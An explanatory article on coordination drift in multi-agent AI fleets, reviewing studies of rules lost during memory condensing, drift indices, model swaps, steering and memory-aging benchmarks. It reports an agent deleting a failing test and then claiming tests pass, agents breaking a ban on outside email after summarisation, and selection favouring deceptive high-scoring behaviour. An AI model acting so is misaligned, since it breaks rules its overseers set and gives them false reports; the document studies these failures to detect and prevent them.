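# Drift of coordination in long-running multi-agent deployments

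## What coordination drift is and how a group of agents holds together

Coordination drift is a gradual, unauthorised move away from rules, roles or shared facts that a group of AI agents once agreed on and followed. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes how it can begin in a single agent. An office assistant has a standing rule against emailing anyone outside the company, so it refuses to forward a contract to an outside lawyer. Later, the software around it summarises its history to save space and leaves out the rule. When the same request comes again, the assistant sends the contract.

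That assistant is hypothetical, but Chen also tested the sequence on seven models. None of them broke the rule while it was in view. After one round of condensing, they broke it in 30% of episodes. Chen made the condensing severe on purpose, so the result shows that the failure can happen but is a poor guide to how often it would happen in an office. The change is sudden in a single agent, but if ten agents share the rule and each condenses its history at a different moment, the group loses the rule one member at a time.

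### Agents and what surrounds them

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions and see their results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides each pass through the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. It turns the model's text into actions, such as editing a file, and turns the results back into text for the model. Some writers call all or part of this software a scaffold.

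A fleet is a set of agents that one operator runs on connected work. Ten copies of the same agent count as ten agents because each works from its own history. A fleet is a mixed population if its agents run on models from different developers or on different model versions.

The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Whatever an agent has to go on about its colleagues and their agreements, beyond what training gave it, has to fit in there. Weeks of work produce far more text than that, which is why long-running agents need memory consolidation: the step in which an agent writes a shorter account of what happened and carries on from that account. ("Compaction" is a common name for the version Chen tested.)

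In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the routine in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work side by side. Each session opens with a prompt that contains the agent's identity, its tools, the current goal, recent chat and its memory file. After 40 actions the agent decides what to add to the file, and when the file grows too long the agent summarises it. Conclusions tend to survive these steps better than the reasons for them. A note that some issue "has been resolved" can remain in the file after the doubts that belonged with it are gone, and the next session starts from the note.

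Even agents that never exchange a message can also influence one another through shared records, meaning any document, log or code repository that several of them read and write. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they had not yet seen any deliberately connect different agents across several parts of the business, but they noted that agents working for different employees may still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

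### What changes while the model stays the same

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) distinguishes agents by three things, which are their context, scaffolding and underlying model. A finer division is more useful for a group that works together over weeks.

| What an agent's behaviour depends on | What can change over weeks of operation |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training sets) | Nothing, until a model swap: the operator replaces the model while memory, tools and task stay in place |
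| Standing instructions | People add, reword and delete rules; summaries drop some |
| Memory | It grows with every session and loses detail at every consolidation |
| Tools | Permissions, interfaces and automatic checks change |
| The other agents | Members join, leave or take up new habits |
| The people in charge | Managers move on and may take the reasons for a rule with them |

Only the first row requires a change to the model. A fleet can therefore pass every test of its models in March and behave differently in May with the same weights.

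How likely agents are to break a rule after their history is condensed depends partly on where the rule is stored. Chen gave three models the same policies through different channels and then had the harness condense the history. Violations did not rise when the policy was in the system message, a block of instructions that the harness preserves whole. They rose by 50 percentage points when the policy was a standing instruction from a user, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. Agents usually agree on rules among themselves in chat or in a shared document, so their agreements start out in the more vulnerable channels.

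Writing the rule into a permanent file helps, up to a point. Many software projects keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells agents how the project does things. Sharma (2026) calls such files "passive text" in *ContextCov* because nothing in them forces agents to comply, and attributes deviations to context limits and to older code that conflicts with the instructions. An agent that reads one line prescribing a new style and fifty files written in the old one has mixed evidence about what the group does.

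Agents also break rules that are in their context. *A Rule at the Top of the Prompt* (2026) reports a small operator's census of 3,623 session transcripts, which found 898 failures that the rules covered. A model labelled each failure, and in about 96% of them both the rule and the cue meant to remind the agent of it were loaded. A second model relabelled a sample of 100 and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact share is uncertain. The contrast with Chen's zero violations probably comes from the kind of rule. Chen tested one clear prohibition against one request that clearly broke it, whereas this operator's rules include habits that apply throughout a session, such as checking a file path before stating it.

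Swapping the model can change how agents treat a rule even when its wording stays the same. *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives a developer's account of working through five configurations of models and tools in three weeks on one codebase. For part of that spring he ran a gate, a software check that blocks an action until a condition is met, whatever the agent believes. His blocked code from being merged unless it came with a permit file and a record of passed tests. The model Codex 5.3 supplied both with its first submission. Composer 2, given a similar task and the same instructions, submitted only the feature and added the other two after the gate blocked it. This is one developer's comparison of a few tasks, but it shows why a written rule alone may not preserve a practice when the model changes.

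### How a group keeps a rule in common

*Illustration (a).* If each agent has a 0.98 probability of holding the current version of a rule, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* agents hold it is 0.98 to the power *n*. That is 0.82 for 10 agents and 0.58 for 27, the number Kozobarich gives for the AI Village. With 27 agents, at least one would therefore be out of date about two times in five.

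Agents that read the same file no longer err independently. If all 27 agents read the rule from one file at the start of every session, and the file is correct with probability 0.98, then all 27 have the current version with probability 0.98. In the other 2% of cases all 27 are wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Shared errors are also harder to notice, because 27 agents following the same outdated rule work together smoothly, without the conflicts that lead someone to investigate when only one agent is outdated. Reid and colleagues cite an empty file in the AI Village that agents took as proof that a contact list existed. A shared file also helps only if agents read it, and Kozobarich found that Village agents wrote onboarding guides but then didn't point newcomers to them.

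Even without a file, the agents' errors are probably not independent. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Agents this alike will tend to misread a rule in the same way. Compared with independent errors, this raises both the chance that all 27 agents are right and the chance that a great many are wrong at once.

Besides the text its members share, much of what keeps a group together is convention, a way of doing things that each member follows because it expects the others to follow it. The standard account is the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which starts from coordination problems, situations in which people do well only if their choices fit together and in which more than one combination would work. For example, it matters little whether everyone drives on the left or on the right, provided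 everyone does the same. In Lewis's first definition, a regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation of this kind is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. A later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in full, adds that some other regularity could have done the same job and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

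On this account, explicit agreement is just one good way to produce the expectations. Lewis imagines four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood and agree to split up, with Morgan taking the north. Years later the campers have forgotten the agreement, and Thomas, who replaced Morgan, never heard of it. He still goes north, because he has the ground to himself there. Lewis calls such an arrangement "metastable", meaning that it can persist indefinitely once started, but a large enough disturbance can end it.

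*Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single individual can also have conventions, between past and future selves. This idea fits an agent that passes work to its later sessions through a memory file. For example, a scheme for naming notes works because the later session looks for notes under the names the earlier one used.

Lewis wrote about people, and a language model may not have expectations in his sense. The philosopher Tyler Burge thought Lewis assumed too much self-understanding even in people, since a community can follow a linguistic convention while believing its language is the only possible one. For agents, a weaker sense of expectation is enough, in which what an agent does depends on what its context and training lead it to predict the others will do.

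Only some agreed rules are conventions, which each agent has reason to follow because the others do. A division of files among programmers is one example. It can survive the loss of the document that set it up, because each agent sees the others keeping to their own files and a clash makes extra work for everyone. It breaks down when enough of the others stop following it. An agent gains nothing by matching its colleagues' obedience to the ban on outside email, so if the text of that ban is lost, their behaviour may not restore the rule.

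Illustration (b) concerns how many replacements a convention can absorb. Suppose ten agents mark a task as taken by posting in a chat, and a newer way is to write it in a log. Two agents gain 1 each if they both use the chat, 1.5 each if they both use the log, and nothing if they differ. If a share *p* of the others use the chat, an agent gains *p* on average by staying with the chat and 1.5 × (1 − *p*) by switching to the log. The two are equal at *p* = 0.6, so an agent does better with the chat only while more than 60% of the others use it.

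Now the operator replaces some agents with a model that always uses the log. After three replacements, each of the seven original agents has 9 colleagues, 6 of whom use the old convention. Keeping the old convention has a payoff of 0.67 and switching has a payoff of 0.50, so the original agents keep it. After a fourth replacement, each of the six remaining original agents has only 5 colleagues who use the old convention. Switching now has the higher payoff, 0.67 against 0.56, and each agent that switches lowers the payoff of the old convention for those still using it.

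The result depends on the newcomers being stubborn, which habits from training could make them. A newcomer that weighed the payoffs would adopt the old way, because even after the fourth replacement 6 of its 9 colleagues would still be using it. Once all ten agents use the log, swapping in four that insist on the chat would not reverse the change, since each of the others would have only 4 of 9 colleagues on the old way. Reversing it would take six. Real agents are less predictable than this, and researchers have run experiments on populations of language models to see whether such tipping points appear.

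### What counts as drift

Coordination has drifted only if the group had agreed on a rule, its members had followed it, and the rule then changed without approval from anyone with authority over it. These three conditions distinguish drift from things that resemble it.

If a fleet has ignored an instruction since its first day, the operator has a compliance problem rather than drift, because there was no practice to move away from. A count of violations doesn't separate the two. The 898 failures in the operator's census may include both rules that the agents once kept and rules that they never kept, and distinguishing them would require a record of earlier behaviour. Sharma's term, "Context Drift", covers deviation from an instruction file whether or not the agents had complied before. Here, drift means a change in the group's practice. Had Meiklejohn's project moved permanently from Codex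 5.3 to Composer 2 with no gate in place, the permits would probably have stopped arriving. That would have been drift in the project, even though the new model had never filed a permit unprompted.

An authorised change can look the same in the logs. Meiklejohn, who owned the project, removed his gate after finding that it had caught no unique bug in its last hundred runs, and he wrote down why. Anyone who later saw only the agents' output might find an agreed practice ending abruptly for no visible reason. Without a note like his, the third question may have no answer a few months later, particularly if the owner has left.

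Useful adaptation is the hardest thing to distinguish from coordination drift. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. Nobody had assigned those roles, so specialising did not depart from any agreement.

Cases where agents improve on a rule they already had are harder to judge, as in illustration (b), where everyone ends up with 1.5 instead of 1. The change was authorised if the operator had left the choice of method to the agents and they settled on the log openly. If the operator had not left them that choice, the change is drift even though everyone gains, and a person or program outside the group may still be watching the chat to see which tasks are taken. The gain is a good reason for the operator to adopt the new method and tell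 everyone who relied on the old one.

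## Definitions and simulations of drift

To detect coordination drift, an operator needs a record of how the fleet behaved while the agreement held and a way to compare later behaviour with it. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a taxonomy and an index for this. He uses "semantic drift" for outputs that move away from the original intent but stay well formed, such as when a financial analysis agent shifts from writing about risks to writing about opportunities. In "coordination drift", agents agree less often, repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. His example is a router, an agent that assigns tasks, which comes to favour some agents and leaves specialists idle. "Behavioural drift" covers strategies that no agent used at the start. For example, a compliance agent might begin storing interim results in the chat history instead of the memory tool, which fills up its context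 window.

Rath's "coordination drift" is narrower than the sense defined earlier, which would also cover the compliance agent's habit if the fleet had agreed to keep interim results in the memory tool.

His Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures in four categories. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline.

| Category | Weight | What the three measures track |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of outputs for equivalent inputs; steps of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
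| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools agents choose; in what order; with what settings |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Share of decisions that reach agreement; messages needed per handoff; how closely agents keep to their own type of task |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs; new types of error; how often people intervene |

Rath rescales each measure so that 1 means perfect stability, averages the three measures in each category, and adds up the weighted averages to get an index. The index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

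With these weights, a complete loss of coordination would not set off the alarm by itself. If all three coordination measures fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, which is not below the threshold. Because the index measures change of any kind, it would also fall if the operator asked for shorter reports, and it would stay near 1 in a fleet that had ignored a rule since its first day.

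*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a drift score that gives a weight of 0.6 to violations of written rules and 0.4 to changes in an agent's mix of actions. The score counts broken rules separately from behavior that is merely new, but someone has to write the rules first. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) presents a measure that can be computed without rules or a healthy baseline. It estimates how much each message helps to predict the reply, and the estimate fell by 87–92% when the researchers swapped in messages from other turns. They have not yet tested whether the measure can detect drift in a running system.

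### Rath's simulated fleets

Rath applied his index to 847 simulated workflows: 412 in enterprise automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. The median workflow had 127 interactions and the longest had 1,847. He treats the workflows as equivalent to between 3 and 18 months of operation.

The index dropped below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. The decline sped up, from 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100 to 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Systems that had fallen below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks, against 87.3% for systems still above 0.85. The systems below 0.70 also needed human help more often (0.98 times per task, against 0.31) and had more conflicts between agents (0.47 per task, against 0.08).

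All of these figures are simulated or projected, although Rath's discussion refers to "our data" and to observation windows of 18 months. He assumed that the simulated agents behave like GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the simulation's parameters determined which outputs counted as correct. The paper doesn't give the rule that makes a simulated agent deviate from one interaction to the next, so a reader can't tell whether the acceleration is a result or an assumption. Less than half of the workflows were long enough to provide data on interactions 300 to 400. Part of the contrast between drifting and stable systems is also circular, because human interventions and agreement between agents are components of the index that Rath used to classify the systems.

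He proposed three remedies and tested each on 50 simulated workflows. Episodic memory consolidation has an agent summarise the past 100 interactions every 50 turns. Drift-aware routing sends work to agents with stable scores and resets the others by clearing their accumulated context. Adaptive behavioural anchoring adds examples of an agent's early work to its prompt, with more examples as its score falls. After 200 interactions, the untreated systems scored 0.67, compared with 0.81 for consolidation, 0.84 for routing and 0.86 for anchoring. The three combined scored 0.89 and required 23% more computation.

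These are also projections, and the one for consolidation looks optimistic because real models lost rules at that step in Chen's tests. Anchoring ties agents to whatever they did in their first 20 interactions, including any mistakes, and would hinder an authorised change until someone replaced the examples.

### Selection by a fixed measure

Rath's agents deviate without anyone modifying them, whereas the Alignment Drift Hypothesis of Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal concerns systems that are modified repeatedly. It holds that when fixed and unreliable measures are used to select the modifications, the system moves away from alignment, meaning from what the people responsible for it intend.

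In a fleet, the process would go roughly like this. The operator tries several changes to the agents' instructions, memory or models and keeps the one that scores best on a set of tests. The tests cover only part of what the operator cares about, and some changes raise the score by weakening something untested, for instance by skipping a log entry that another team relies on. The operator keeps such a change because it looks like an improvement. The next round uses the same tests, so the operator sees no reason to undo the change and may choose another like it. After many rounds the losses have added up, even though every change passed the tests.

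It matters that the measure is both fixed and unreliable. Tests that change from round to round have different blind spots, so later tests can catch mistakes that earlier ones missed. The type of error also matters, because purely random errors let some bad changes through without favouring them.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a closely related process. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a score on an alignment test. The correlation between the two, ρ, measures how good the test is. Models with higher scores leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief "deceptive" if it scores well but has negative value, regardless of intent.

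When value and score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25% for a useless test (ρ = 0), about 10% for ρ = 0.8 and zero for a perfect test. With the useless test, selection raised the share to about 35%, because it removed low-scoring beliefs and kept high-scoring ones regardless of their true value. Average true value hardly changed, going from zero to −0.03. Better tests raised it, up to 0.40 for a perfect one. In this version of the simulation, an unreliable test helps less than a good one but does not push the population away from alignment.

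The outcome is worse when the starting pool includes a cluster of harmful beliefs that score as well on the test as the benign ones. The result then depends on which kind is more common. Average true value ended at about zero when the harmful cluster made up 30% of the beliefs, and below zero when it made up more. Selecting more aggressively made little difference to where the population ended up.

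Whether the Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds therefore depends mainly on what the candidate changes look like. The simulation cannot show this, because Eicher chose the clusters by hand. But the hypothesis could plausibly hold for coordination rules, since many of them take time for the agent that follows them and benefit someone else. If the operator's score counts finished tasks, dropping such a rule will usually raise the score. Eicher got the best results by combining evaluators that improved, tests that changed and new variation among the models. Only this combination significantly reduced deceptive beliefs without lowering test scores.

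### Growth or levelling off

Rath's decline accelerates, and losses under a fixed measure add up round after round. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose instead that deviation settles at some level and then fluctuates around it. A single equation can represent both views:

d(t+1) = (1 − k) · d(t) + e

Here d(t) is the deviation from the agreement at step t, e is the new deviation that each step adds, and k is the share of existing deviation that corrections remove each step. Suppose e is 0.02, the fleet starts with no deviation, and the arrangement stops working when d reaches 1.0. Without correction (k = 0), d grows by 0.02 a step and reaches 1.0 after 50 steps. With k = 0.1, corrections remove more as d rises, so growth slows and d levels off at e/k = 0.2, where the amount removed (k · d) equals the amount added (e).

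| k | Deviation after 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 (deviation breeds more deviation) | 0.22 | 1.69 | Grows ever faster |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Grows by 0.02 a step |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.79 | Levels off at 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | Levels off at 0.2 |

A negative k produces the kind of acceleration that Rath reports. With a small positive k of 0.01, deviation eventually levels off, but it first passes 1.0, after 69 steps instead of 50. The first three rows are almost the same after ten steps, so a short experiment can't distinguish them.

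Dongre and colleagues ran two short experiments. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, despite successive requests to be more conversational or add an anecdote. In the other, models played customers with a fixed goal in simulated retail and airline conversations. The researchers measured deviation as the divergence between the model's probabilities for each next token and GPT-4.1's. This divergence fluctuated over about eight to ten turns but did not grow steadily. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model.

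They then fitted the change from one turn to the next as a + b·d, which is the equation above with a = e and b = −k. The fitted k was 0.96 for GPT-4.1, 1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. They read this as a restoring force, but a simpler explanation is that each turn's divergence was an independent random draw around a fixed average. An unusually high turn would then tend to precede a lower one, and the fit would give k = 1 without any correction. Values close to 1 mean that little deviation carried over between turns, but they don't show what would happen if a small amount did carry over and build up over hundreds of steps.

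The fits are rough in other ways. With reminders, the fitted k for Llama 3.1 8B was 2.44, which taken literally describes swings that grow every turn. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, while the levels for the other two models fell. The experiments are good evidence that deviation need not grow visibly with every turn, though they are weak evidence about a fleet that runs for weeks.

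In a fleet, k stands for whatever brings agents back to the agreement, including reminders, checks that catch departures, and corrections by people or other agents. The new deviation, e, comes from sources such as lossy summaries, misread messages and newcomers with different habits. Since the level is e/k, halving e lowers it as much as doubling k.

Drift depends as much on what agents correct toward as on how strongly they correct. If each agent corrects a tenth of its distance from the other agents' current behavior, rather than from the original rule, the agents stay close together. But their average still moves by e at every step if they all deviate in the same direction. Measured against the rule, the fleet has k = 0, even though any two agents look well coordinated when compared with each other.

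Checks by a similar agent may also contribute less to k than they seem to, because a reviewer that tends to miss the same errors as the agent it reviews will leave many of them uncorrected. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures, but choosing one from a different vendor made no further significant difference.

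Real breakdowns need not follow a smooth curve. In *Vending-Bench*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text). According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The derailments showed no clear connection with the context window filling up. In the equation, k would be adequate up to some point and then fall close to zero, so an average over many runs would hide the risk of derailment.

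An agent can also inherit drift from another agent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models trading simulated stocks mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but often adopted the drift of weaker agents when they continued from those agents' histories.

### Correcting agents from inside the model

Reminders work through text, whereas Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Drift No More*, correct the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. They adopt the view of Dongre and colleagues that drift is divergence from behaviour consistent with the goal. Their method, ATLAS, is meant to maintain task fidelity (alignment with the current objective), role alignment (keeping to the assigned role) and state freshness (using the latest valid shared information).

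A pilot study covered 14,832 labelled turns from 200 conversations among ten agents. In one conversation, the agent assigned to write to memory began answering users directly at turn 47, while the planner used a budget figure that had changed 12 turns earlier and the coordinator pursued an objective the group had already replaced. Across the whole set, these three kinds of failure tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.78.

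ATLAS first runs descriptions of the task, the role and the shared state through the model and extracts the main directions that each produces in the hidden states. It combines these directions into a matrix K, giving more weight to any that serve more than one purpose. As the model generates text, ATLAS replaces each hidden state h at one chosen layer with h + αKh, where α is a small number. This strengthens the parts of h that point along the task, role and state directions. After every turn, the stored state directions lose 5% of their weight, which halves it in about 14 turns. ATLAS also adds a direction when there is sufficiently new information.

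When twelve agents ran on the same model, they stayed within their roles 93.5% of the time with ATLAS, compared with 83.8% with the best competing method and 73.8% with ordinary prompts. They used the latest valid information 81.2% of the time with ATLAS and 72.4% with the best competing method. With agents from six model families, ATLAS again scored highest on both measures, at 89.1% and 75.6%.

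The result on whether agents kept to their roles is more informative than the paper's curves of alignment over time, because a separate model judged it. The curves compare hidden states with the same directions that ATLAS pushes them towards, so they would improve almost by construction. It is also unclear how much the steering contributes. On a test of long-term memory, the full system scored 54.1%. Removing only the steering lowered the score by 2.0 points, while giving agents the same descriptions as text in their prompts, without steering, lowered it by 5.2.

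Without ATLAS, all three qualities declined as conversations went on, role alignment most of all. Dongre and colleagues would have missed a decline that slow. Pramanik and colleagues capped each episode at 200 turns, which is short by the standards of a working fleet, and nobody replaced a model or took over the project during an episode. The method also requires access to hidden states, so operators who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use it.

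### Keeping rules in force

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* that stating a rule at the start is not enough. They define constraint drift as the loss of a safety rule's "operational force" while agents work. A rule has this force if it is available when an agent acts, applies to the authority under which the agent acts, can be checked against the action's effect, and leaves enough evidence to reconstruct the decision afterwards.

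A rule can weaken in memory, as when "do not delete outside auth" (the folder with the login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files". It can also weaken in delegation, when permission to read becomes permission to edit, or in communication, when a secret key ends up in a message between agents. If logging is poor, nobody may be able to tell whether a deletion was authorised. Pressure to succeed can also weaken a rule, as when an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that the tests pass.

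Their remedy is to store each critical rule outside the agents as a signed record with a version number, a scope and an expiry date. A gate checks every critical action against the current record and blocks any agent working from an outdated version. In the equation, the gate reduces e because it stops departures before they happen, whereas a reminder raises k.

To test part of the idea, they replayed 4,979 recorded traces of agents handling sensitive information in healthcare, finance, law and business. A filter on final answers reduced the share of traces with a leak in the answer from 27.2% to 2.9%, but 68.8% still had a leak in messages between agents or in shared memory, which an operator who looked only at final answers would have missed. Checking every message and memory entry as well reduced the 68.8% to 4.6%.

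Because this was a replay, the agents could not react to the checks. In a live system, if a check removed a detail from an agent's message, the agent might fail at its task or find another way to pass the detail on. Checks can also be too strict. One policy the researchers tried stopped every forbidden disclosure but also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. Many agreements can't be turned into software checks. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to be careful with some data, and would leave such rules to written policy, human review or escalation.

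## Controlled tests of memory growth and model replacement

Agents have to remember any agreement that software can't enforce. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) presents AgingBench, the most detailed controlled test of how well memory holds up over many sessions. It tests an agent whose model weights stay fixed, and some runs switch partway through to a different model for maintaining the memory.

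### Four ways memory ages

Compression aging is the loss of information when an agent writes or rewrites its memory. The agent has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. For example, a coding agent that condenses months of project history may drop the version number of a library the project depends on.

In interference aging, the information is still stored and correct, but similar entries make it harder to retrieve. For example, an assistant that serves many clients might look up one client's budget and find another's.

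Revision aging is a failure to keep up with change, as when a personal planner keeps enforcing a dietary restriction after the user has lifted it. Questions about "derived state", such as how many times a value has changed, are even harder because the agent must work out the answer from the whole history of updates.

Maintenance aging comes from changes the operator makes to an agent. For example, the operator might replace the model that maintains the agent's notebook. If the new model deletes a note that the old one would have kept, the agent loses a fact it already had because of the replacement.

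### How the test works

A program generates a timeline, a series of dated conversations between a user and an assistant. The six scenarios are research, lifestyle, project decisions, software planning, a personal notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email. In the main experiments, a timeline has 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. In the first eight sessions, the user states a set of facts, such as a library membership number. Later sessions include 12 rival values for each fact, such as the membership numbers of an uncle and a cousin. A few other details, such as the user's current coworking space, go through 24 versions.

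At ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50, the agent answers questions with a name or a number, and a program compares the answers with a key. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model than those tested, answered 99% of the questions correctly when it could read the whole history. Most wrong answers in the experiments are therefore due to the agent or its memory rather than to bad questions.

The ten memory systems fall into three families. Two search an index of the original text, and the simpler of these, Naive RAG, stores every exchange unchanged. Three put the whole memory in the prompt, much as the AI Village does with its memory files. In Self-managed, the model adds, edits and deletes notes in a notebook. Summarize rewrites everything into a new summary after each session, while Consolidating keeps the latest session word for word and folds older ones into a summary. Both have a word limit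 of about 2% of the history they cover. In the remaining five, a model turns conversations into separate items that the agent can search later.

The table gives results for eight of the systems when GPT-6 Luna both maintained the memory and answered the questions. Lower is better.

| Memory system | Compression: share of facts missing at session 50 | Interference: fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Revision: share of changed details answered with a wrong version |
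|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| MemoryOS | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Mem0 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| SimpleMem | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Self-managed | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Summarize | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Consolidating | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts, but they often return an outdated version. Systems that consolidate memory rarely return an outdated version of a fact that keeps changing, but by session 50 they have lost nearly every fact that the user stated once and never changed.

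### Locating the fault

A wrong answer can come from writing, reading or use. The memory may never have stored the fact properly, the search may have missed it, or the model may have misused what it found. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. In the first, the agent works normally. In the second, a perfect search returns every relevant item from the agent's own memory, including misleading rivals. In the third, the agent receives the relevant exchanges from the original conversations. If A1, A2 and A3 are the accuracies under the three conditions, then:

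- reading error = A2 − A1
- writing error = A3 − A2
- use error = 1 − A3

In one timeline, the user's budget app is PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank. Much later, the user mentions that someone called Alex uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. At session 50, when asked which bank the user's own app works with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. The results for two of the six show how the diagnosis works, with a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0.

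| Condition | Naive RAG | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory, own search (A1) | 0 | 0 |
| Own memory, perfect search (A2) | 1 | 0 |
| Original exchanges (A3) | 1 | 1 |
| Error | Reading: 1 − 0 = 1 | Writing: 1 − 0 = 1 |

Naive RAG's search found the sentences about both banks but not the ones that identified CoinWatch as Alex's app. Mem0 stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and nothing in its memory linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. Better search would fix Naive RAG's failure but not Mem0's.

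The third condition is easier for the model than practical use because the evidence arrives without clutter. With GPT-6 Luna at session 50, use errors were 2% to 3% on clean evidence. Mixing the same evidence into what the agent had been reading left the rate at 2% for Naive RAG but raised it to 14% for Consolidating and 20% for Mem0.

### Replacing the model that maintains the memory

At session 30, the researchers handed the memory, unchanged, to another model from the same developer, which wrote and reorganised all later entries. The original model still answered the questions. This test is narrower than a full model swap, in which the new model would also read the memory and act on it. It also isolates the effect of changing the model better than developers' accounts of swaps, where several things usually change at once.

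Each run had a matching run in which nothing was replaced. Maintenance loss is the share of facts in memory at session 8 that were still in memory at session 50 without the replacement, minus the same share with the replacement. A negative value means that more of those facts remained in the run with the replacement.

| Memory system | GPT-4o mini → GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna → GPT-4o mini | Haiku 4.5 → Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 → Haiku 4.5 |
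|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managed | −0.21 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Summarize | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Consolidating | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| Six searchable systems that use a model | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

Naive RAG isn't in the table because it has no memory-writing model to replace. The other searchable systems lost almost nothing, since a new model adds items but mostly leaves the old ones unchanged. In the three systems that put the whole memory in the prompt, the new model can rewrite all of it.

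The largest loss, 0.64, occurred when a newer model took over from an older one. Without a handover, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts by session 50 under Consolidating, whereas Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. After the handover, retention moved towards the newer model's level. The same happened with the notebook, but there the handover helped, because GPT-4o mini alone lost 76% of the facts and GPT-6 Luna alone lost only 9%. Luna could not recover notes that were already gone, but it deleted fewer of the rest.

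Results varied a lot between timelines. The −0.21 has a standard deviation of 0.30 across 18 timelines (standard error about 0.07), so the gain is probably real. The 0.24 for Summarize has a standard deviation of 0.50 and is only about twice its standard error. The 0.64 rests on 12 timelines, and the paper reports no spread for it. It is large enough that its direction is probably right, but it is not a reliable estimate of the typical harm from upgrading a model.

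The word limit also causes some of the loss, which has little to do with the model's judgment. In one Summarize run, the mention of the user's favourite cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence, moved towards the end of the summary as the summary grew, and by session 30 it was 93% of the way through. Over the next five sessions, every rewrite by GPT-6 Luna exceeded the limit, so the harness cut off the end and the brand disappeared.

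### What a stronger model repairs

According to Zhu and colleagues, a stronger model repairs only the stages it performs, as seen in accuracy on the fixed facts at session 50.

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Self-managed | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Naive RAG | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Consolidating | 7% | 2% | 8% |

With the full history in context, performance depends entirely on how well the model reads it, and the newer models do far better. They also write much better notebooks. In Naive RAG, the model chooses the search terms and reads the results, but the index determines which passages are returned, so even a better reader can't use passages the search misses. Under Consolidating's tight limit, all three models lost nearly everything.

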